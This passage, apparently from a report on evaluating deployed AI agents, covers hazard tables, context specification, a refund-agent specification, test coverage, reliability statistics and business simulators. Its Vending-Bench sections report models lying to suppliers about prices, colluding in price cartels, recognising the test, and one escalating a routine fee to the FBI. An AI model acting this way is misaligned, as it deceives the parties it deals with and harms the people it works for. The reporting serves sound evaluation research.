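| Vector | Training data, input data, interfaces, monitoring | Customers' messages, the link to the payment service |
| Protected characteristics | Age, disability, language, race | Customers who write limited English |
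| Assets | Data, money, staff, computing power | Refund money, order records |

Assessors first choose an application and decide which level of the system to examine, such as its design or its day-to-day operation. They then look for hazards that arise from combinations of entries. Each hazard gets a row in a table, with its source, the event that triggers it, an entry from each category and its possible effects. One of Khlaaf's rows concerns a skin-cancer classifier whose training data doesn't properly represent some groups of patients. The application is health, the vector is training data and the protected characteristic is race. The classifier may miss a cancer when someone uses it on darker skin.

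For the shop, an assessor who combined "input data" with "language" might think of a customer who writes "lamp come broke, I no want other". The agent could take this as a request for a replacement and close the case without a refund. An assessor who considered only the payment service, or only the typical customer, could easily miss this failure.

The assessors then rate each hazard on four levels of severity and five of frequency, and combine the ratings into an index that shows which hazards to deal with first. They rate the hazards again after each set of fixes until no unacceptable risk is left. The weak point is the frequency ratings, which Khlaaf doesn't offer a way to estimate because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. Those ratings would have to come from tests or records of use.

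The method is also laborious. Khlaaf asks assessors to consider every category and subcategory. Even if they used only the main entries on the lists, a single application would have about 6,400 combinations of user, vector, protected characteristic and asset. Most would be irrelevant to a shop, but assessors would still have to check them.

Khlaaf's comparison with aircraft certification implies that evaluators needn't wait for a way to test a general model on every conceivable task. But they need a new assessment when the use changes, even if the same risk appears in both uses, because its causes and consequences may differ. A model that misreads dates might cost a shop an occasional refund, but in a hospital it could cause a patient to miss a dose of medicine.

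The comparison does not settle how similar two uses must be to share an assessment. Two shops with the same tools, harness and returns policy could probably share most of an assessment, but a shop and a bank could not. The comparison is also limited because an aircraft keeps its certified design until someone applies to change it, while a model's maker may replace the model behind a service every few months.

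### Starting from what people in the workplace care about

A hazard table records what could go wrong, but a shopkeeper also wants to know whether the agent is worth having. Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026) start from such questions in *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification*. Their process, context specification, turns what people in a workplace care about into things an evaluation can observe.

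They illustrate it with a hypothetical publicly owned rail operator. The company has 1,000 employees and wants to use an AI system to help hire for safety-critical controller jobs in 20 regions. The system ranks applicants and predicts how well each would do, and human-resources (HR) staff can ask a chatbot about individual candidates.

The evaluation team first collects the organisation chart, hiring figures, the vendor's documents, the emails that explain why managers want a review, the relevant regulations, and a list of the people involved, including the applicants. It then maps the existing hiring process, interviews HR staff and managers, and watches selected staff try a mock-up. A language model can help summarise policies and suggest topics. But Holmes and colleagues expect the team will usually have to talk to people to learn about informal workarounds, incentives and time pressure,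 which seldom appear in documents.

Next, the team turns people's concerns into constructs, which are named properties that an evaluator can measure only indirectly. The question "Is this tool creating rework for my staff, or actually saving time?" is about productivity. The worry that the tool shifts liability to frontline workers is about accountability, and the question of who benefits and who takes on new risks is about fairness. The concern that employees will depend on the tool and lose important skills is about over-reliance.

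For each construct, the team describes a linking mechanism, which is a plausible path from the system's behaviour to an effect on people. It also chooses indicators that an evaluator can record. For over-reliance, the mechanism is that HR staff, who have many applications and little time, may get used to trusting whoever is at the top of the list. Possible indicators are how often staff override the ranking, in which direction, and whether they read the chatbot's summary before the application. The team records the concerns, constructs and indicators in a document called the Context Brief, along with the workflow, the constraints, the decisions the evaluation has to inform and any remaining uncertainties.

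The brief also separates what evaluators can test offline from what they must observe in place. Offline, they could give the ranking system pairs of applications that differ only in the candidate's name and compare the results. But if over-reliance comes from workload, an offline test won't reveal it, because the test doesn't recreate the pressure of having 80 applications to read by Friday.

A low override rate would still be hard to interpret, because it could mean that staff trust the system too much or that its rankings are good. To tell which, the evaluator needs cases in which the system is wrong and a careful person could notice. Briggs, Westling and Skeadas include such cases in a hypothetical example in *Real-World AI Evaluation Design and Planning*. Students take a quiz that an AI tool generates and marks, and evaluators look for correct answers that the tool has marked as wrong.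 A student who objects is relying on the tool less than one who accepts the mark. In a separate exercise, teachers, students and others try to get the tool to do a student's work, such as writing a complete essay, and record which requests succeed.

Neither example tests whether the process works in a real organisation. Holmes and colleagues acknowledge that many organisations lack the skills to run it, that internal documents are often incomplete or out of date, and that office politics can limit what people will say or allow into the record. For example, an employee may not want to question a tool that their manager bought.

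### What each approach leaves out

Suppose a customer asks the shop for a refund on a £190 lamp eleven months after buying it. An evaluator can use an ODD to decide whether this case belongs in the test. But the ODD doesn't establish whether a refund would be the right result, and it works best for checkable conditions, such as a price or a date. Khlaaf's categories would prompt the evaluator to ask who could lose from a mistake and how. They don't cover benefits, what an agent is allowed to do, or how the world changes while the agent works. These omissions are less surprising in a paper from early 2023, whose examples of general models include GPT-3 and Bard.

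Context specification could reveal things the other two approaches would miss, such as staff spending every Monday dealing with promises the agent made over the weekend. But Holmes and colleagues don't set hard limits and have no equivalent of restrictive mode to settle what happens in a case nobody mentioned. An organisation could combine the approaches by asking people what matters, writing a boundary, looking for hazards inside it, and narrowing the boundary wherever a hazard is too serious or too hard to detect.

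### Can anyone draw a boundary around a general system?

People will find uses for a general-purpose system that its maker never considered, so a critic might conclude that nobody can write down its domain. Engineers have a similar worry about much narrower systems. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which deals with aircraft that land with the help of cameras, points out that developers often use machine learning because they can't specify the operating domain well, so they have the model learn from examples what they can't write as rules.

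The objection is convincing for a model that anyone can use for anything, but weaker for a particular deployment. The shop only needs rules for deciding whether a case is inside the boundary. It doesn't have to list everything customers might write, just as Shakeri didn't have to list everything that might happen on a motorway. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) distinguishes general-purpose from domain-specific agents by the range of tasks they support. The shop can build a domain-specific agent on a general-purpose model by giving the model a few tools and a narrow job. Researchers disagree about what can be learned by assessing the model apart from any use, but the shop can write its rules without settling that.

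Those rules will still be imperfect. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) notes that ODDs can only approximate real conditions. The shop's owner may write "customers" while thinking of people who buy one lamp for a bedroom. If a hotel then orders 300 lamps and complains, its complaint, like the hiking trail, would be inside the boundary only because nobody had thought of it.

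A boundary also doesn't guarantee that the system works inside it. In the samples from comma.ai's data, 30.8% and 26.4% of the images on which software versions disagreed sharply were within the ODD. The boundary doesn't show which situations are common either, so an evaluator still needs a way to sample from the domain.

The boundary helps evaluators interpret results. If the agent passes a message in Polish to a member of staff, a stated language requirement lets the evaluator count the handover as correct. Without that requirement, the evaluator can't determine whether the agent failed. A boundary also makes it clearer who is responsible for a mistake. OpenODD requires manufacturers to supply a defined ODD and makes operators responsible for keeping the system within it. If a vendor sells the shop an agent for English messages and the shop offers it to customers in Polish, the resulting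 errors are largely the shop's fault.

### A specification for the shop

An agent's boundary has to cover what it is allowed to do as well as what it can do. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) gives the example of a robot that can move through a crowded hospital corridor but is not allowed to at certain hours under hospital policy. The paper proposes a layer of software that compares each plan with the ODD, blocks the parts that fall outside it, and triggers a minimal risk condition if the system leaves the ODD. The shop's agent is in a similar position, since the payment service would let it send £5,000 as easily as £5.

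The shop's specification could fit on one page. The figures below are illustrative, and the last column lists what would detect or prevent a breach.

| Item | Inside the boundary | What checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Answering questions about orders and refunding them under the returns policy | Staff, who read a sample of conversations |
| Unlisted cases | None, except that customers may word their messages however they like | The model |
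| Users | Customers who enter a code sent to the email address on an order from the past 12 months | The harness |
| Data | Messages, order records, the returns policy, and delivery data refreshed within the past six hours | The harness |
| Tools | Looking up orders and deliveries, replying, requesting a refund, opening a case for staff | The harness, which offers no other tools |
| Permissions | Refunds to the original payment method, once per item; no changes to orders or addresses | The payment service and order system |
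| Money limits | £200 in total per order, £1,000 a day across all orders, 5p of model use per message | The payment service and the harness |
| Languages | English, including misspelt and second-language English | The model |
| Exclusions | Injuries, legal threats, suspected fraud, complaints about staff | The model |
| At the boundary | No further payments; tell the customer when a person will reply; send staff the conversation and a list of actions and promises | The harness blocks payments; staff confirm that they have the case |

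The specification is restrictive overall but permissive about wording, since the shop can't predict how customers will write. The rule on delivery data protects customers whose returned goods have arrived but don't yet appear in the records. The £200 limit applies to the whole order because a customer with two £120 lamps could otherwise get £240 through two requests.

Code enforces the limits on money, tools and users, but the model has to recognise the exclusions itself. A customer might write three messages about a cracked lamp and mention only in the third that it gave her a shock. The evaluator should try many cases like this and fewer that test the payment limit by asking for £201. If the agent keeps missing injuries, the shop could send every complaint about electrical goods to staff. Staff would then handle many routine refunds, but the harness could apply the rule by looking up the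 product in the order record.

Like a car, an agent can cause harm by stopping. If it tells a customer to throw the lamp away and then hands over the case before paying the refund, a member of staff may ask her to send the lamp back. The handover therefore includes the agent's promises as well as its completed actions. At 2 a.m. no staff are available to take the case, so the agent needs to give the customer a realistic time for a reply. Tests should include cases on both sides of the boundary, because an agent that handles every permitted refund correctly may still argue with a customer it should have passed to a person.

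The shop also needs measures of success, which it can find using the method of Holmes and colleagues. If staff ask "Will we spend our time clearing up after it?", the construct is rework. One indicator is the share of handed-over cases in which an employee has to ask the customer for the same information again or withdraw a promise. The shop can measure this only by watching real cases. But it can test offline whether the agent refunds the right amount under the returns policy, using invented orders for which staff have agreed the correct refund.

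Finally, the page needs a date and the versions of the model and harness it applies to. If the shop later raises the limit to £500, its earlier tests will provide no direct evidence about refunds between £200 and £500, where customers and fraudsters may behave differently because more money is at stake.

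## Choosing test situations that cannot all be listed

Once the shop has a specification, an evaluator still has to choose which of the permitted cases to run. Ten attributes, such as the type of product and the customer's tone, with only four possible values each make 1,048,576 (4¹⁰) combinations. Even if each case took a single 5p message, running them all once would cost more than £52,000, and somebody would still have to grade the results.

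The best test cases depend on what the shop wants to learn. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, distinguishes debug testing, which looks for faults so that developers can fix them, from acceptance testing, which estimates how often a system will fail in use. Difficult and unusual cases are good for finding faults, but acceptance testing needs cases like those the shop ordinarily handles, because the failure rate on difficult cases is a poor forecast of the rate in an ordinary week.

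### Covering combinations

Some faults appear only when two conditions occur together. An agent might handle sale items and gift vouchers correctly when they occur separately, but get the refund wrong when a customer buys a sale item with a voucher. Ten attributes with four values each form 45 pairs of attributes, and each pair has 16 combinations of values, which makes 720 combinations to cover. Each test case includes 45 of them, so a few dozen well-chosen cases can cover them all, though fewer than 16 cases cannot.

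A covering array is a set of tests that covers every combination of t factors. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* explains why this method works well for ordinary software. In studies between 1999 and 2004, one or two factors caused most failures, progressively fewer failures involved three or more, and all or nearly all involved at most six. If no failure involves more than t factors, the array will include the conditions for every failure.

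Covering pairs isn't enough, as NIST also points out. The ten attributes have 7,680 combinations of three values, and each case contains 120 of them, so 30 cases include at most 3,600. If refunds go wrong only for sale items bought with a voucher and given as a present, the test may miss the error. Covering every combination of four values takes at least 4⁴ = 256 cases, and covering every combination of six takes at least 4⁶ = 4,096.

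AI models can also fail on combinations that a pairwise test leaves out. In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) asked four small vision-language models questions about images after distorting the image, the question or both. They used five kinds of distortion for each, at four strengths, giving 400 combinations per question. In one example, a model still correctly answered "black" after either a slight blur or a few garbled characters, but answered "brown" after both. Two Qwen models failed under at least one combination on 26–29% of the questions they had answered correctly under each distortion alone. A set of 25 tests that covered every pair of values found only 53–57% of these questions. With the same number of tests, starting with the strongest distortions found 65–68%, and using an order based on other models' failures found about 80%.

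Many questions had a weak spot, but fewer than 0.6% of the combined tests on them failed. A user who rarely sends a blurred photo with a garbled question might never notice these failures. To judge how much they matter, an evaluator needs to know how often each combination occurs in use, which a covering array doesn't show.

### Generating cases from written rules

The evaluator also has to specify a covering array's attributes and values in advance. They can come from an ontology, a formal description of the things in a domain, their properties and the rules that connect them. Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, generate test scenarios for business agents this way. For every regulation in the ontology, their algorithm generates at least one case in which the agent should apply the rule and one in which it should detect a violation. If a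 rule has a numerical threshold, the algorithm adds cases just above and just below it. In the shop, the £200 limit would produce requests for £199.99 and £200.01. The algorithm also generates cases for each business measure the agent has to calculate, and cases designed to trick the agent into misusing each action it is allowed to take.

In a trial with 1,800 scenarios and 125 regulatory requirements from the United States and Vietnam, scenarios generated with the ontology covered 48.3% of the requirements, and those built around invented user personas covered 33.1%. The ontology's advantage over asking a language model for test cases was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Tuan and Sanyal withheld 30% of the ontology from the generator to keep the trial from being circular, which may have lowered its coverage. The ontology didn't clearly produce better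 cases, but an ontology is still useful as a list to check cases against.

Experts can supply the list where there are few regulations. Truong, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Generating Valid Context-Specific Benchmarks through Expert Guidance*, worked with US school social workers to complete a template describing who uses a chatbot, what a good answer involves and how situations vary. A language model then used it to write test prompts. The researchers measure coverage as the share of expected groups that have enough examples, with a partial penalty for groups that have too few. In the shop, one group might be "damaged goods, angry customer", with a minimum of five examples. They note that prompts outside the expected groups can be a sign that the template was too narrow.

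Each of these measures is a percentage of a list that somebody wrote. Nobody can list every situation that a military command system will meet, so testers can't calculate what percentage of all situations they have covered. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) propose that testers declare an operational space, sample it in a structured way and claim coverage only of what they declared. The shop could report that its tests cover all 720 pairs in the current version of its specification, and another evaluator could check this. The claim wouldn't extend to customers whose cases differ in an attribute that the specification leaves out.

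Richard and colleagues borrow the idea from automated driving and don't test it. They expect it to be harder to apply in their field because commanders can't state battle conditions in advance the way engineers can state road types and weather, and because an enemy will try to manipulate the system.

### How often each kind of case occurs

A fault can be common in a test and almost irrelevant in use. Zhao cites Adams's study of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure, on average, once in roughly 5,000 years of operation. Fixing 100 such faults would prevent one failure every 50 years, a tenth as many as fixing a single fault that causes a failure every five years.

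Software reliability engineers use an operational profile, which lists the kinds of situation a system encounters and how often each occurs in use. If testers draw cases at random with these frequencies, the failure rate in the test is an estimate of the failure rate in use. Two shops with identical agents can have different failure rates if one sells lamps to households and the other sells fittings to builders, because the agents encounter different mixes of situations.

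*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) objects that an agent's operational profile is open-ended, because the agent may encounter web pages, tools and instructions that its designers did not list. A narrow job like the shop agent's reduces this problem, but even researchers who use the method for language models often lack real usage data. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) had none, so it simulated profiles by weighting existing benchmarks. The shop can at least count how often each kind of case appears in its past correspondence.

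Knowing how often each attribute occurs isn't enough if the attributes depend on one another. Suppose the parcel is late in 10% of cases and the message is angry in 10%. An evaluator who draws the two independently will combine them in 1% of tests, but angry messages about late parcels might actually make up 8% of cases. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* presents a method for handling such dependence and demonstrates it on automated trains. The modeler states how often each value occurs overall and gives simple rules for how one attribute influences another, such as how season affects temperature. An algorithm then calculates a probability for every combination, and the tester draws cases according to those probabilities.

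The modeller should keep dividing the kinds of case until the system is about equally likely to fail on any case within a kind. In the shop, "damaged goods" would need dividing if the agent did worse when customers sent no photograph. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* concedes that nobody can do this fully in practice, but argues that a rough model is better than a covering array, which ignores frequencies. If "abusive" is one of four types of tone, a covering array would typically make about a quarter of the test customers abusive, even if only 2% of real customers are.

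*Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* derives the domain from recordings instead. Its method gives each recorded condition a zone of influence that fades with distance, and combines the zones into a score between 0 and 1. A new condition counts as inside the domain if its score is above a threshold. The researchers tested the method on two parts of an aircraft collision-avoidance system whose true domains they knew. More than 99% of the accepted conditions were inside the domain. But the method accepted only 59–63% of the conditions inside the domain for one part and 46–66% for the other, depending on the threshold, because the recordings missed large areas of the domain.

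The method draws a boundary but doesn't show how often conditions occur within it, because it ignores repeated observations. It also can't separate safe conditions from unsafe ones in the recordings. If the shop used its old refund records this way, the domain would include refunds that staff should not have given and omit customers who gave up before writing to the shop.

### What the counts support

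Suppose the evaluator has drawn cases at random from the operational profile, and the agent fails on any such case with probability p. The chance that n independent runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean test, the evaluator sets this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p. After 300 clean runs, the shop can claim a failure rate below 1% with 95% confidence, because an agent with a failure rate of 1% or more would complete 300 runs without a failure less than 5% of the time. If the shop handles 1,000 cases a month, there could still be nearly ten failures a month. Supporting a claim of "below 0.1%" takes about 3,000 clean runs. A single failure raises the number of runs needed to support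 "below 1%" from 299 to 473.

A test that allows no failures often rejects good agents. An agent that fails only 0.5% of the time has a 22% chance of completing 300 runs without a failure. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* gives a formula for choosing a test size that limits both the chance of rejecting a good agent and the chance of accepting a bad one. If the shop wants a 95% chance of accepting an agent that fails 0.5% of the time, and at most a 5% chance of accepting one that fails 1% of the time, it needs about 3,130 cases.

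The test doesn't have to contain each kind of case in the right proportion, as long as the evaluator corrects for the difference. Suppose the agent succeeds on 98% of routine cases and 60% of hard ones. In an ordinary month, when 90% of cases are routine, it will succeed on

0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 60% = 94.2%.

After Christmas, when only 60% are routine, the same agent will succeed on 82.8%. The general formula is

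S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ,

where s is the success rate on each of the k kinds of case in the test, w is that kind's share of cases in use, and the shares add up to 1. Without this step, two careful testers can disagree about the same system. In an example from *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, an image classifier recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester with 900 cats and 100 dogs reports 94% accuracy, and one with the numbers reversed reports 86%. Weighted by the actual ratio of cats to dogs in Germany, the figure is 90.7%.

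The shop can also use one test for both of Zhao's purposes by including more hard cases than it expects to receive and reweighting the results. With 100 routine and 100 hard cases, the standard error is about 1.4 percentage points for the ordinary month and 2.1 points for the month after Christmas. With 180 routine and 20 hard cases, which matches the ordinary month, the standard error for the month after Christmas would be 4.4 points.

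The formula works only if the test included every kind of case that occurs in use. If 5% of cases are bulk orders from hotels, which nobody tested, the shop has no success rate for them to put in the formula. If the remaining cases are still split 90/10, the shop can only say that overall success will be between 89.5%, if the agent fails on every hotel order, and 94.5%, if it fails on none.

A correct average can hide a serious problem in one group. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* describes a hypothetical train that is allowed to miss at most one in 100 million people on the track. A train that missed one in 10 billion light-skinned people and one in 50 million dark-skinned people would roughly meet this requirement if the groups were equally common. Setting the requirement for each group separately avoids this problem, and the shop could do the same for customers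 who write limited English.

### From a benchmark's questions to similar questions

Benchmark scores raise the same problem of what a sample represents. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a NIST document by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), addresses it by separating two meanings of a score. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the questions in the benchmark, while generalized accuracy is performance across the wider population of similar questions that the benchmark samples.

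The difference between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy is clearest when a model answers consistently. If it always gets the same 90 of 100 questions right, its benchmark accuracy is 90% with no uncertainty. But another 100 questions from the same population might be easier or harder, so its generalized accuracy could plausibly be between about 84% and 96%. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the document, two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

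To estimate generalized accuracy, Keller and colleagues use a generalized linear mixed model (GLMM). In a simple version of such a model, the probability p that an AI model answers a question correctly depends on the AI model's ability, a, and the question's difficulty, d:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − d.

The evaluator estimates a fixed ability, a, for each AI model, but treats the difficulty of each question, d, as a random draw from a bell-shaped distribution. An AI model with a = 2 has an 88% chance of correctly answering a question of average difficulty (d = 0) and a 50% chance when d = 2. The generalized accuracy is this chance averaged over the whole distribution of difficulties, instead of over only the questions in the benchmark.

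NIST used data from 22 language models on three benchmarks and found that generalized linear mixed models (GLMMs) gave narrower margins of error for generalized accuracy than simple averages did. The extra precision depends on further assumptions, such as the shape of the distribution, which evaluators can partly check. Evaluators can also use GLMMs to see where the variation in scores comes from. The language models averaged about 83% on two of the tasks, but their scores varied more from question to question on word problems about tables, and more between repeated attempts at the same question on a logic task. An evaluator should write more questions in the first case and run more repeats in the second.

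The wider population still consists of questions like those in the benchmark, so even a precise estimate of generalized accuracy doesn't establish external validity.

### Where the calculations break down

Some kinds of case don't occur to anyone in advance. At a Vietnamese bank, Tuan and Sanyal tested an agent that checks new customers against a United Nations sanctions list. It processed 27 cases correctly but missed two matches, because a faulty rule removed the accents from Vietnamese names. An evaluator could easily have listed nationality and type of account as attributes without thinking of accents.

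The shop can estimate what share of cases its list misses by drawing 300 past cases at random and checking whether each fits a listed kind. If all 300 fit, the 3/n rule implies that unlisted kinds probably made up less than 1% of past cases. But staff may put an unusual case in a familiar category, and past cases can't involve products the shop hasn't started selling.

The 3/n rule also requires independent runs, and repeated runs of one invented complaint are not independent. In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) had three models read hazard warnings from web pages about nine chemicals, ten times per chemical. Gemini 2.5 Flash failed seven times, always on the same chemical. The researchers estimated that the whole experiment was equivalent to between 9 and 267 independent runs. When they counted chemicals instead of runs, the upper end of their estimated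 failure rate for the best model, GPT-5-mini, rose from 3.6% to 33.5%.

For n runs in groups of m repeats, a standard approximation to the effective number is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between repeats, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if they always agree. If the shop runs 30 complaints ten times each without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 1% when ρ is 0, 5.5% when it is 0.5, and 10% when it is 1. A clean test gives no clue to ρ, because there are no failures to show whether they cluster. The cautious choice is to count complaints, so the shop would need 300 different ones to support "below 1%".

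Fraudsters choose their messages deliberately. If one wording in 10,000 persuades the agent to refund a lamp that never existed, 300 random tests have only a 3% chance of including it, but a fraudster who finds it can use it every day and share it with others. The average failure rate is then the wrong measure. The shop needs people or programs to search for the worst case, and it needs to report their results separately. The shop's daily limit on refunds would cap the loss even if the search missed something.

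The mix of cases can change even without fraudsters. Tunctürk and colleagues checked how much this mattered for a system that combined three models' answers by majority vote. When they let the share of simpler cases vary from 5% to 35% instead of fixing it at 20%, the range of their estimated failure rate widened from 2.6 to 3.8 percentage points. Uncertainty about the models themselves had a larger effect. The shop's agent is more sensitive to the mix because its success rates on routine and hard cases differ by 38 percentage points.

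If the success rate for each kind of case stays the same, the shop can work out in advance what share of hard cases it can tolerate. If that share is h, overall success is (98 − 38h)%. To keep overall success at 90% or above, the shop would have to send some hard cases to staff if they made up more than about 21% of the total.

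## Simulated worlds with time, other parties and consequences

Separate test cases can't show how an agent's mistakes build up. If a shop's agent promises a customer a new lamp but never opens a case for staff to send it, nothing seems wrong until she writes again three weeks later. By then the agent may have made the same promise to twenty other people. To catch failures like this before release, evaluators build simulators, which are programs that stand in for the customers, suppliers, stock and calendar and respond to what the agent does.

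### Inside Vending-Bench

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) describes a simulator in which an agent runs a vending machine. Backlund and Petersson work at Andon Labs, which tests AI agents. The agent starts with $500 and pays a fee of $2 a day. It must find suppliers, buy stock, set prices and collect the cash. These steps are easy individually, and the benchmark measures whether a model can keep doing them for simulated months.

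The agent can send email, search the web, and check its storeroom and bank balance directly. Stocking the machine, emptying its cash box and changing its prices are physical jobs, so a second AI agent, the sub-agent, does them in place of a human worker or robot. The main agent gives it instructions in ordinary language and can query it afterwards about what it did. The harness shows the model only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history, but provides a notepad and two databases for storing information.

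Time passes only when the agent acts. Each tool moves the clock forward by 5 minutes to 5 hours. The agent can also skip to the next morning, when it receives a list of sales and notice of any new email. A model can therefore think for a long time before acting without using up simulated time.

The agent finds wholesalers through web searches and writes to them. If the address belongs to a real business, the simulator looks up what that business sells, and GPT-4o writes a reply in its name. To place an order, the agent has to give the products, quantities, delivery address and account to charge. The goods arrive a few days later.

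The customers are a formula. For each product, GPT-4o picks a normal level of daily sales, b, a reference price, r, and a price elasticity, e, which sets how strongly sales respond to price. Leaving out some details, daily sales at price p are

b × (1 + e × (p − r)/r) × m,

where m combines the effects of the weekday, the month, the weather and the range of products on offer. Suppose a machine normally sells 8 cans a day at $2 and the elasticity is −1.5. At $2.50, the price is 25% above the reference, so sales fall by 37.5% to 5 cans. The simulator then adds some random noise and makes sure that sales don't exceed the stock. These numbers come from a language model's idea of demand, and Backlund and Petersson didn't fit them to sales records.

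An agent's score is its final net worth, which is the sum of its cash, the money still in the machine, and its unsold stock at wholesale prices. Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages, and a run ended early if the agent couldn't pay the fee for ten days in a row. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,218 and o3-mini $907. One person played for five hours and finished with $844. Every model's worst run ended below the $500 it started with.

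Those models are now obsolete, but their failures still show why evaluators run long simulations. Most began with the same small misunderstanding. On the morning of the expected delivery date in a supplier's email, the agent told the sub-agent to stock the machine, although the goods might not arrive until later that day. The sub-agent reported an error. The models often treated the error as a sign that something had gone badly wrong, where a person would have checked again in the afternoon. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business closed, noticed that the $2 fee was still leaving its account, and tried to report this to the FBI as a cybercrime. In another, o3-mini described its tool calls in words for about 1,300 messages instead of making them.

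Full memory doesn't explain these breakdowns. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopped selling an average of 51 days after its 30,000-token memory filled. Across nine models, the correlation between the day the memory filled and the day sales stopped was only 0.167. In another experiment, with GPT-4o mini, agents with more memory did worse.

In the simulator, the early restocking could end the business, while a test made of separate cases would have counted it as one error among many. But the severity depended partly on Andon Labs' choice to send an email that gave a date but no time, so the frequency of these collapses is a poor guide to how often an agent would ruin a real vending business.

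### Vending-Bench 2

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* has replaced the original. Every run now lasts a simulated year unless the agent goes bankrupt, and agents are scored only on their final bank balance. Some suppliers quote unreasonable prices or switch the goods, and even honest ones bargain hard. Deliveries can be late, suppliers can go out of business, and unhappy customers can demand refunds. Andon Labs based these changes on its experience with real vending machines. It had also helped with Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), in which Claude ran a small office shop for about a month.

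The newest scores are in 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report from mid-November, and in Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), from September.

| Model | Average balance after one simulated year, to the nearest $100 |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,500 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,500 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,400 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,200 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,500 |
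| Claude Fable 5.2 | $9,600 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,200 |

With only five or six runs per model, the order at the top is uncertain. Gemini 4 Carbon leads GPT-6 Astra by just under $1,000, but Andon Labs gives a margin of $1,074 either way for Astra's score alone. The ranking also changes if the buyer cares about cost, because a simulated year costs $810 in model fees with Astra and $104 with GPT-6 Sol.

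Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in a year, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. The leading model makes roughly a quarter of that. The $63,000 figure is a calculation, and nobody has played a full year to confirm it.

The reasons for low scores have changed since the first version. The best models now keep working steadily all year, and much of the difference between models comes from the prices they pay. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that GPT-5.1, an older model, trusted suppliers too much and once paid one that had already gone out of business. Claude Fable 5.2 was too suspicious. It recognised the test, recalled from the published paper that each product had an elasticity and a reference price, and suspected a trick when a supplier closed or a customer complained.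 Its orders were too small to get wholesale prices, so it paid 40% more for the same goods. According to 新智元, Andon Labs considers this caution only part of the reason for the model's low score.

A balance also doesn't show how the agent earned the money. Claude Opus 5.5 was paying one supplier $1.35 for a soda when it told another that it paid $1.00, a discount it had requested and been refused. The second supplier matched the $1.00 price. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the correct figure was in the model's context or the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up. By this standard, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 also lied to suppliers, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

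*AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (Vending Times, 2026) describes a competitive version in which several agents run machines at the same location and can email one another under pseudonyms. Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined a price cartel in all six of its games. Claude Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it each time. When each model ran alone, Opus 5.5 earned less than Opus 5, so a shop that chose its agent by balance would pick the one that fixes prices.

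These lies are real behaviour, since nobody asked the models to lie. How often they would occur in a real company is much less certain, because the instructions tell the agent that only its bank balance counts. A real supplier might also ask to see the invoice, or stop dealing with a customer who had lied.

### Worlds built from commercial data

Later simulators use more data from real businesses. *Business Arena* (Pan, Lian and colleagues, 2026) puts an agent in charge of a shop that buys from suppliers and sells to business customers across borders. Its products, prices, minimum orders and delivery times come from real listings on Alibaba.com, and its tariffs and seasonal demand follow outside sources. Most of the team work at Alibaba.

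The agent chooses what kind of shop to open, buys its first stock and applies for permission to trade in each market. It then works one day at a time with more than 60 tools. When it ends the day, even if it has done nothing, buyers choose among all the sellers, competitors change their prices and advertising, shipments move and bills come due. A product that is profitable one month can lose money the next because a tariff has risen.

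The agent also has to judge evidence of varying quality. A festival calendar clearly shows when demand will rise. Search data from Google Trends arrive late, so the agent has to work out whether interest is still growing. Rumours of coming events may be false, but a careful agent has enough public evidence to tell stronger signals from weaker ones.

Among 15 models, average final net worth ranged from $20,856 to $188,488. The best models more than doubled their starting capital, yet 51% of all runs lost money. To judge whether the best result was good, Pan and colleagues wrote fixed strategies that used only information available to the agents. The strongest continually updates its estimates of demand from public evidence and its own sales, and uses them to set prices and move money between products. It earned more than twice the best model's average. Its designers presumably knew how the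 arena works, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, but it shows that much higher returns were possible.

*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) also simulates vending machines, 20 of them, in factories, offices, housing, shopping areas and universities. The agent has 180 simulated days, 40,000 yuan and a shared warehouse. Orders take three days to arrive. Restocking costs 35 yuan per machine for each day a worker visits. Products expire, and the agent is fined 1,000 yuan for each expired item sold. It has to restock often enough to avoid empty shelves without wasting money on visits.

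The simulator gives each product on each machine an attraction score,

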